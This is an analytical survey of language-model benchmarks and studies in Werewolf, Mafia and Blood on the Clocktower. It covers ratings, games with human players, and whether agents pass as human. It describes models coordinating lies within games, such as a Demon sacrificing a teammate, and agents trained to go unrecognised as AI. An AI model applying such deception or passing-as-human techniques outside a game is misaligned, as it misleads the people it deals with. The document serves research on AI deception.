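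Only the last change directly blocked the plan that worried the designers. The drop of about four points that came with it is smaller than its margin of error of about six, so it isn't clear that the change helped.

The tournament itself had 31,472 games between eight models. Its main rating starts with v(a, r), the share of games that model a won in role r. The lead of model a over model b in that role is

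v(a, r) − v(b, r).

Game Arena weights these leads using an imaginary contest, because a plain average over all games would give most weight to the villager, the most common role. In the contest, one player picks the role that best separates two models, and two others each try to pick the stronger model for that role. A solution, called a correlated equilibrium, assigns a probability to each combination of models and role, and the designers use the solution that spreads these probabilities most widely. A model's rating is its average lead over its opponents across roles, weighted by these probabilities, after an adjustment that gives less weight to differences that could be luck.

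| Model | Equilibrium rating | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +0.10% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 0 |

Both methods rank the models in the same order, although some adjacent models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are too close to separate. Most equilibrium ratings are negative because the mixture gives more weight to strong opponents. The Elo gap between first and last implies that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in first place, beat the last-place model about 70% of the time when they were on opposite sides. That is a large advantage in an eight-player game, where the other six players also affect the result.

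GPT-5 mini came last here but first in He and colleagues' tournament, where its opponents were older or much smaller models. The two results are compatible because a rating only measures a model's strength relative to the others that took part. The change from whole sides to single seats may also have affected the results.

In the ratings by role, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the seer, perhaps because they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. The designers also looked for good teammates by comparing the win rates of sides that differed in one model. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped in every role, while GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models were generally poor replacements. These results mostly match the overall ranking, so they provide little evidence that particular models work especially well together.

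The large number of games made the ranking much clearer. The full results contained no cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the designers found about two per random sample of 1,000 games. Readers of a smaller tournament could easily mistake such chance cycles for real differences in style.

### What current models do in Blood on the Clocktower

In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had language models play Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. The evil players know each other, and one of them, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good players win by executing the Demon. Every player has a role with its own power or handicap, and players can talk in private. Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games, with copies of one model on the good side and copies of another on the evil side.

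GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By the Elo formula, GPT-6 Astra should win about 92% of games between them. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports a larger gap, 580 points, between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March. With only 386 games, the order of closely matched models is uncertain, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to luck.

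In one game, GPT-6 Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who might be evil. A teammate whose power didn't depend on staying alive privately suggested that the Demon accuse it, writing, "I'm expendable." The village executed the teammate, and a good player whose role revealed the identity of executed players confirmed that it had been evil. The village then trusted the Demon, who survived to the end and won.

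In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The village had correctly identified the Demon, but one evil player could become the new Demon if the old one died. That player joined the accusers and proposed a test: if the game continued after the execution, the village should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. The claim was true, and executing the Saint would have made evil win immediately. The Saint called the proposal a "fair deal", and the Demon used its last words to support it.

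These plans are far more elaborate than any in the published GPT-3.5 game from 2023, in which a seer kept secret the identity of the werewolf it had found and most players passed instead of voting. The rules and prompts have changed too, and Patel picked these games because they were impressive. But the agents adapted their lies to one another's roles and to evidence that would appear a day later, which requires much more than a convincing denial.

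The same games show how detection can fail. Claude Opus 5.5's village had good evidence that the Demon's accusation was true, but that didn't prove the accuser was good, because evil players can sacrifice a teammate, just as human werewolves sometimes vote against one another. In the second game, the Saint overlooked the possibility that a new Demon would keep the game going. Patel concludes that models can combine their evidence to uncover conspiracies but are still limited in long-term strategy and reasoning. According to Blanco, OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic came mainly from the good side, where its models were more skeptical of isolated evidence, while the two companies' models were almost equally good at lying.

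All the evil players in each game were copies of the same model. When one GPT-6 Astra agent proposed its own execution, another had to understand the plan and play along. Copies may find this easier than two different models would, or a model and a person. Patel's games show that GPT-6 Astra can deceive a rival model with help from copies of itself, but they don't test whether it could carry out the same plan with a different partner.

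### Other models are not a sample of people

Play between different models exposes some kinds of dependence on copies. If a werewolf's lies work only because copies of its own model never question them, the werewolf should do worse against other models. Tournaments that give a whole side to one model can still miss private conventions, because villagers who share a code have copies as teammates. Game Arena tests for these conventions better because it mixes models within each side.

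But models built by different companies can still have the same habits, because they learn from much of the same writing and developers train them to be helpful in similar ways. In Game Arena's chess tournament, for example, all 11 models favored the same opening, the Sicilian Defense, even though they came from five companies. The designers had to add a second tournament with 20 different starting positions to see how the models handled more variety.

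Something similar may happen in Werewolf. Game Arena's score for successful voting was close to 1 for every model, which the designers attribute to players agreeing on a target during discussion and then voting together. People may be less orderly, so a werewolf that has learned to steer a quick consensus might have trouble with a villager who ignores the discussion, holds a grudge or changes their mind at the last moment. Testing it against more models that follow the consensus wouldn't reveal this problem.

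He and colleagues tested whether their ratings depended on the choice of opponents by recalculating each model's rating separately against strong, middling and weak ones. The ratings changed by only 8 points on average. This is reassuring about comparisons within their group of models, though the check combined 18 games and wasn't specific to Werewolf. No people took part, so it can't show whether the ratings would hold for them.

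There is some reason to expect part of the ranking to carry over to games with people. Across the ten models, ratings in hidden-role games correlated at 0.81 with scores on a test of general knowledge and at 0.90 with scores on a test of understanding what other people know and believe. Winning therefore seems to depend partly on broad ability, not only on tricks that work against other models. But the models differ so much in size that many abilities will rise together, so the correlations can't show which ones matter against human players.

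Conversation is the part of the game most likely to change when people play. When He and colleagues removed discussion from Werewolf, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from 725 points to 232, and the win rate of GPT-5-mini's village fell from 96% to 30%. Most of the difference between models therefore came from how they talked and how they used what others said. People write shorter messages, leave things out and may not trust a polished argument. A model that ranks first because it communicates well with other models could lose much of its advantage when it plays with people.

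Researchers often don't test their Werewolf agents with human players. In *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025) used Werewolf Arena to test agents that switch between supporting likely allies and attacking likely opponents. They argued that a fixed strategy doesn't always work in human competitions. With GPT-4o-mini, their method raised the werewolves' win rate from 40% to 60%, but with 30 games per version, the margin of error on that difference is about 25 percentage points. They list the lack of human trials as a limitation, citing time and cost.

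Researchers could test cross-play ratings by using them to predict how often each model will win in games with people, and then running those games. The ratings would still be useful if they ranked the models correctly, even if people were much harder or easier to beat than models.

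## Language models playing alongside people, 2024 to 2026

A few groups have run small numbers of games with people that could be used to check cross-play ratings. Zelai Xu and colleagues had already put one agent among six people, and Wu and colleagues had put one person among eight agents. Later researchers tried other mixtures, and some also asked people which players were AIs. Their answers don't measure how well an agent plays, since it can win even when everyone knows it is an AI, or pass for a person and still lose.

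### A model as sheriff and eight students

In *Helmsman of the Masses?*, Du and Zhang (2024) studied opinion leadership, the ability to shape what others in a group believe and do. Their seven-player version of Werewolf has a sheriff, who chooses the speaking order, sums up the discussion and recommends a vote.

Before voting, each player guesses the others' roles and gives each guess a confidence c from 5 to 10. A player whom someone takes for a werewolf gets a reliability score of 11 − c from that person, and any other player gets c. The first measure of leadership is

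ratio = average score the others give the sheriff / average score they give one another.

A ratio above 1 means the other players trust the sheriff more than they trust each other. The second measure, decision change, is the share of the other players who switch to the sheriff's choice after the sheriff's closing speech. To calculate it, Du and Zhang collected a provisional vote from everyone just before that speech.

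The researchers then invited eight students from a Chinese university who knew the game. Each played five games in typed English with six copies of the model GLM-3. The students couldn't become sheriff in these games, so the sheriff was always a copy of GLM-3. In about 20 further games, a student was the sheriff and models were the voters.

| Sheriff | Voters | Ratio | Votes switched to the sheriff's choice |
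|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-3 | GLM-3 | 1.054 | 12.6% |
| GLM-3 | Students | 1.341 | 8.3% |
| Student | Models | 1.231 | 22.6% |

Du and Zhang concluded that GLM-3 can win people's trust but has trouble changing their decisions. The students did trust the sheriff more than they trusted the other models, but it's less clear that they trusted it more than GLM-3's own copies did. The difference in ratios could come from students using more of the scale. For example, a student who gives the sheriff 8 and everyone else 6 produces a ratio of 1.33, while a model that gives 7.4 and 7 produces 1.06. The main model-only games had no sheriff's election, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, because ten model-only games with an election gave a ratio of 1.068.

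The evidence on influence is even weaker. Even if the students cast 100 votes in all, the margin of error on 8.3% would be about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between students and models. The models' tendency to follow a human sheriff is more striking, but that result comes from only a few students.

In interviews afterward, all eight students said the models were easy to recognize. The models kept urging others to share more information and did little analysis of their own. They also made factual mistakes, such as accusing a player of staying silent when that player's turn to speak had not yet come. The published GPT-3.5 game from 2023 is full of similar appeals to share observations.

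Every other player was a model, so the students had no other humans to confuse them with and the test wasn't blind. It identified a fault that people notice, but it couldn't measure how often they would notice it if some of the other players were human. Du and Zhang also report no win rates for the students' games.

### An agent that decides when to speak

In most of these studies, a program controls when each player talks. People in a group chat decide for themselves, and both silence and constant chatter can look suspicious. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) built an agent for Mafia games in which anyone could write at any time during the game's day phase.

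The agent first calls a language model to read the chat and decide whether to send a message or wait. Its prompt encourages it to speak up if it has written less than 1/n of the messages, where n is the number of active players, and to listen if it has written more. If it decides to speak, the agent calls the model again to write the message, and the program then waits one second per word to imitate typing.

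The LLMafia collection contains 33 games with 93 people. Each game had 7 to 12 players, one of them an AI agent. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters (8B) ran the agent in 21 games, and one with 70 billion (70B) ran it in the other 12. People knew that one player was an AI but not which one, and everyone got a new name for each game. After a game, the researchers asked the human players to identify the agent.

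| | People | 8B agent | 70B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per day of play | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Words per message | 4.0 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Repeated messages per game | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Different words used per game | 29 | 67 | 30 |
| Human players who picked it out | – | 59.6% | 14.9% |

In a game of average size, a person guessing at random would find the agent about 15% of the time. People recognized the 8B agent 59.6% of the time, far more often than chance, although Eckhaus and colleagues at first presented that rate as a sign that the agent was hard to detect. With the 70B agent, people did no better than chance. They gave 11 correct answers out of 74, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 25%, and perhaps higher because people in the same game read the same conversation.

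The 70B agent wrote more like a person than the 8B agent did, but it also gave people less text to judge. It sent about five messages per game, compared with ten for the 8B agent, and its messages were shorter. A person judging the 70B agent saw roughly 35 of its words, compared with more than 100 for the 8B agent. Its games also ended sooner. Some of the improvement may therefore come from saying little, and people might have detected the 70B agent in a longer game.

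Both agents' timing was close to human timing, though more regular. Their wording was easier to distinguish from that of humans. A simple statistical classifier separated the 8B agent's messages from human ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. Eckhaus and colleagues don't mention testing it on messages it wasn't trained on, so the score may be too high. Even if the difference in wording is consistent, players may not notice it during a 15-minute game.

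Eckhaus and colleagues describe the agents' win rates as similar to those of people, both as mafia and as bystanders. But each game gives only one result for the agent, so the margin of error is about 21 percentage points for the 8B agent and 28 for the 70B agent, and larger for each role separately. A bystander's result also depends mostly on the other bystanders. The games show that an agent could join a group of people without obviously ruining its side's chances, but not that it played as well as a person.

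Writing few messages may have helped the model, because on a given day the player who had written the most messages was by far the most likely to be voted out.

### Learning from good and bad moves

*Multi-agent KTO*, by researchers at Fudan University and the technology company ByteDance, reports the test with the strongest human players. The researchers built their agent, MaKTO, by further training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model, in two stages.

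In the first stage, the model learns from people. Seventeen experienced players annotated 331 games and wrote down the reasons for their speeches, votes and night moves. The researchers added strategy tips from online players and explanations of Werewolf slang, such as "golden water" for someone the seer has cleared. MaKTO therefore did not learn to play with people from agent-only data.

In the second stage, the agent plays in games with a varied group of models and learns from single responses that the researchers' program labels good or bad. Many training methods need pairs of responses to the same situation, but a player in Werewolf makes only one speech at a given moment, and nobody knows how another would have gone. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, needs no pairs. Let s be the situation, y the response,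 π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The method first measures how much more likely the response has become:

r = ln(π(y | s) / π₀(y | s)).

In its standard form, leaving out the weights on good and bad examples, the method then gives the response a value of

σ(β(r − z)) if it was good, and σ(β(z − r)) if it was bad.

Here z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point, β sets how sharply the value changes, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training raises the average value, which makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. Because σ flattens at both ends, a response whose probability has already shifted a lot has little further effect on training.

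The labels come from three sources. Fixed rules label most night moves and votes. For example, they label a witch's move as good if she poisons a werewolf. The other players' votes determine labels for speeches, on the reasoning that someone who gets voted out probably spoke badly. A strong outside model, such as GPT-4o, also checks speeches against the facts of the game.

Labeling each step this way worked better than labeling all the winners' moves good and all the losers' moves bad. In tests with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version, step-by-step labels produced an average win rate of 54.5% against other agents, compared with 45.8% for labels based on who won. Playing new games also improved the win rate. A version that took its good and bad examples only from the annotated human games averaged 37.4%, compared with 53.4% for the full method in the same comparison.

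Agents cast the votes that label a speech, so this stage still rewards whatever agents find convincing, though the variety of models in the group should reduce this problem.

### Expert players and a blind test

The researchers tested MaKTO with 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. In 20 nine-player games, MaKTO filled all the seats on one side and people filled the other. It won 5 of 10 games as the village and 7 of 10 as the werewolves, or 60% overall.

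MaKTO won 12 of 20 games, where a side equal to the human players would average 50%. Its true win rate against these players could be from about 39% to 78%, so it may have been slightly weaker than they were or much stronger. Matching them is still a far harder test than matching volunteers who may never have played. But all of MaKTO's teammates were copies of itself, so the games didn't test whether it works well with human teammates.

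A second set of 30 games mixed people and agents on the same sides. Each game had between two and seven people, and agents of several kinds took the remaining seats. MaKTO won 61.8% of its games (± 8.3 points), ranking fourth among all the players, while the people averaged 54%. The difference is within the uncertainty, but there is no sign in these games that MaKTO's success depended on having copies of itself as teammates.

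In both sets, the researchers had every person judge whether each of the other players was human or AI, without telling them beforehand that AIs were taking part.

| Agent | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6% |
| Rebuilt version of Wu and colleagues' agent | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B after imitating people only | 53.0% |
| MaKTO | 48.9% |

If everyone answered, the 20 games with separate sides would alone have produced 360 judgments of MaKTO, though from only 14 people. The researchers compare MaKTO's 48.9% with a chance level of 50% and conclude that it passed.

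That chance level assumes that a guessing player says "AI" half the time. If people thought most players were human, they would call an AI human more often than not even if they could partly tell the difference. For example, if they called 20% of the human players AIs, then calling MaKTO an AI 48.9% of the time would show that they could partly tell it from a human. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of player would be (48.9% + 80%)/2, or about 64%. The detection table doesn't include how often people mistook each other for AIs, so nobody can tell how well MaKTO blended in. The comparison with GPT-4o is less affected by this problem because the same group of people judged both models, and MaKTO was clearly more humanlike.

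In the third row, imitating people accounts for nearly all of the improvement over GPT-4o, and the later games against varied models changed the figure by only four points. Those later games had more effect on winning, raising the 72-billion-parameter model's average win rate against other agents from 54.6% to 61.0%.

### One person and four agents on video

*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, July 2026) describes an agent that plays by video. A person speaks to a camera, and one model transcribes the speech and describes the person's face and gestures. A second model works out the other players' roles and writes a reply, which an animated character delivers.

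The agent's training material came entirely from games between copies of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The researchers took 3,000 speaking turns from 500 such games and trained the model to name other players' roles and cite the evidence. A correct role earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. For each correct answer, a program also removes pieces of evidence from the game record and has the model guess again. If removing a cited piece doesn't change the answer, the model loses 1/k points, where k is the number of pieces it cited. If removing something it didn't cite changes the answer, the model loses half a point. For example, a correct guess with four pieces of evidence, one of them irrelevant, earns 0.75 points.

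Unlike ordinary self-play, this training teaches the agent to identify the players' actual roles and doesn't reward it for persuading copies of itself. That may help when it plays with people, but it still learns what werewolves sound like from games without human players.

Sixteen volunteers each played five games with four agents. Ten had played Werewolf before, four knew only the rules and two were new to it. The researchers drew the agents at random from five kinds and gave them all the same video equipment. The plain agent uses ReAct prompting. SLA is based on the 2023 agent of Zelai Xu and colleagues, and LSPO is a rebuilt version of that agent's 2025 successor. The successor's developers had not reported any win rates with people.

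| Player | Games won | Votes against it per game | Votes from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 45.2% | 0.31 | – |
| Plain agent | 20.0% | 3.45 | 0.88 |
| ReCon | 22.7% | 3.09 | 0.65 |
| SLA | 38.8% | 2.23 | 0.39 |
| LSPO | 42.9% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| CaM-Wolf | 46.8% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

A win rate below 50% can still be above average in these games. If the five kinds of agent appeared about equally often, the average player won about 36% of games, because most players were on the village side, which usually lost. CaM-Wolf and the people both did better than that.

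Each kind of agent would have played about 64 times, so its win rate has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 12 points. The plain agent was clearly worse than CaM-Wolf. The differences between CaM-Wolf, LSPO and the people are much too small to rank them, and even SLA's eight-point deficit could be due to chance.

The votes are more informative than the wins. Counting only the agents' votes, the five kinds of agent received 2.57, 2.44, 1.84, 0.38 and 0.16 votes per game, in the same order as the table. People and agents thus largely agreed on which players looked suspicious. This is some evidence that an agent that avoids suspicion among other agents can also avoid it among people, although the person heard the agents' accusations before voting and may have followed them.

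Win rates in agent-only games were a less reliable guide. SLA and CaM-Wolf each won 60% overall in seven-player games against plain GPT-4o agents, while LSPO won 48%. SLA attracted about ten times as many votes as CaM-Wolf and five times as many as LSPO in the games with a person. The two tests used different numbers of players and different opponents, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the human player. Still, anyone relying on the agent-only results would have expected SLA to do better than LSPO.

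Zhang and colleagues didn't test recognition. With one person and four animated characters in each game, there was nobody to mistake for anyone else.

### Persuasive models and compliant people

Other research examines how players influence a group, regardless of skill. In an August 2026 study, He, Huang and colleagues used a 70-item questionnaire to place models and people on a scale from 0 for compliant, meaning inclined to listen and accommodate, to 100 for persuasive. The models scored between 86.0 (GLM-4) and 94.6 (Kimi K2). People were generally more compliant, and their scores varied more.

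In eight-player Werewolf games between models with randomly dealt roles, the less persuasive models won 54–57% of the time and the more persuasive ones 40–51%. He, Huang and colleagues suggest that pushing an argument attracts scrutiny, while listening can help a player cooperate as a villager and hide as a werewolf. With 72 games per model, the margin of error on each win rate is about 12 points. The models also differ in many ways besides persuasiveness, and their persuasiveness scores span less than nine points on a 100-point scale.

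Changing who played which role produced larger differences. Persuasive werewolves won only 10% of games in two arrangements, and compliant werewolves won 45% in two others. But the published figures suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 were the werewolves in both 10% arrangements. These are old models, and weak play could explain their losses at least as well as a persuasive style could.

Twelve people then took part in 20 games, each with one person and seven models. The researchers had excluded eight other volunteers who answered the questionnaire too quickly or too slowly, or scored below 35 on it.

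| Person's side | Won with the person | Won in the matching games without people |
|---|---|---|
| Village | 7 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Werewolves | 8 of 10 | 9 of 20 |

He, Huang and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the pattern among models, and people's success as werewolves fits the idea that compliant players hide well. But if the person made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one for the werewolves would occur about 12% of the time. The gap for the village is even easier to explain by chance. People may make good werewolves among models, but the study does not establish this or show that compliance is the reason.

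The models' speech may also have made hiding easier. In one published game, models from four companies all began their first speech with the same sentence about looking at speeches and votes first, and three others shared a different opening. Seven models are unlikely to have arrived at two shared openings independently, so the researchers' software probably supplied some of the wording. A person among such players would stand out as human, but that wasn't grounds for suspicion in these games.

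### Why the results differ

The tests asked quite different things of an agent.

| Test | People and agents in each game | Games | People's experience | Recognition of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Zhang | 1 and 6 | 40, plus about 20 with a human sheriff | Knew the game | Easy, according to all eight students |
| Eckhaus and colleagues | 6–11 and 1 | 33 | Varied, all fluent in English | 59.6% or 14.9%, depending on the model |
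| *Multi-agent KTO*, separate sides | 3 and 6, or 6 and 3 | 20 | Over 1,000 games each | 48.9% for MaKTO over both sets |
| *Multi-agent KTO*, mixed sides | 2–7 and 2–7 | 30 | Over 1,000 games each | Included in the figure above |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 and 4 | About 80 | From none to experienced | Not tested |
| He, Huang and colleagues | 1 and 7 | 20 | Not a condition for taking part | Not tested |

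The strength of the model affects how easily people recognize it. Eckhaus and colleagues changed from an 8B to a 70B model without redesigning the agent, and the share of people who could identify it fell by about 45 percentage points. Such a large drop is unlikely to be luck, even though the two sets of games differed in length and had mostly different participants. No comparable test isolates the effect of a stronger model on winning games with people. Most of the models in these games are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra and the others in Patel's games of Blood on the Clocktower, so their failures don't show that current models would fail.

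Training can make up for some weakness in the model. CaM-Wolf and the plain agent both started from general-purpose models, but CaM-Wolf won more than twice as often. Like the agent of Zelai Xu and colleagues, it was trained without records of human games. Human records seem to be most useful for making an agent sound like a person. MaKTO learned players' slang and habits from experts, whereas GPT-4o had only its general knowledge of how people write.

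The share of players who are human also matters. CaM-Wolf could win with the trust of the other agents even if the human player found it odd, whereas Eckhaus and colleagues' agent depended almost entirely on human votes. The two agents' win rates therefore can't be compared directly, even though both groups compare their agent with people.

Expert players should be better at catching a werewolf's lie, but they also share conventions that a well-trained agent can learn. An expert might trust a player who uses the term "golden water" correctly, while a beginner might not know what it means. MaKTO could therefore do well among experts and still confuse the two newcomers in Zhang and colleagues' study.

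Language and medium affect both the agent and the people. Du and Zhang's students typed in English, their second language, and had to enter their moves in a fixed computer format. This may have made them less persuasive, though their success as sheriffs suggests the effect was small. A model has far fewer chances to contradict itself in quick text chat, where four-word messages are normal, than in long speeches. Video adds faces and voices, but CaM-Wolf receives them as written descriptions and replies through an invented face, so even that test was very different from people sitting around a table. Volunteers preferred two-way video to text and found it more natural, but they were judging the experience rather than the agent's play.

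### Winning without passing, and passing without winning

Several agents were good at either winning or passing as human, but not both. According to Eckhaus and colleagues, the 8B agent won about as often as people did, but most people could pick it out afterward. The rebuilt version of Wu and colleagues' agent was as recognizable as GPT-4o but beat other agents more often, with an average win rate of 55.0% compared with GPT-4o's 49.6%. The version of Qwen trained only to imitate people was almost as hard to recognize as MaKTO but won less often.

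Werewolf doesn't reward either side for finding AIs. If the organizers deal the roles at random, a villager who correctly decides that Player 3 is a machine has learned nothing about whether Player 3 is a werewolf, and should ignore it. People may not do so, and an agent that everyone distrusts for being an AI would fare worse in the votes for a reason unrelated to its role. Being recognized could also help the agent, if people came to regard its strange remarks as normal for a machine rather than as signs of guilt.

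None of the tests measured which of these happened. Eckhaus and colleagues asked people to identify the agent only after the game, when knowing the result and the eliminated players' roles could have affected their answers. Researchers could instead ask each player before every vote who seems to be an AI and who seems to be a werewolf, then check whether the two suspicions are correlated when the AI is innocent. They could also tell a random half of the groups which player is the AI. If the agent won equally often in both halves, passing as human would have made little difference to its chances of winning.
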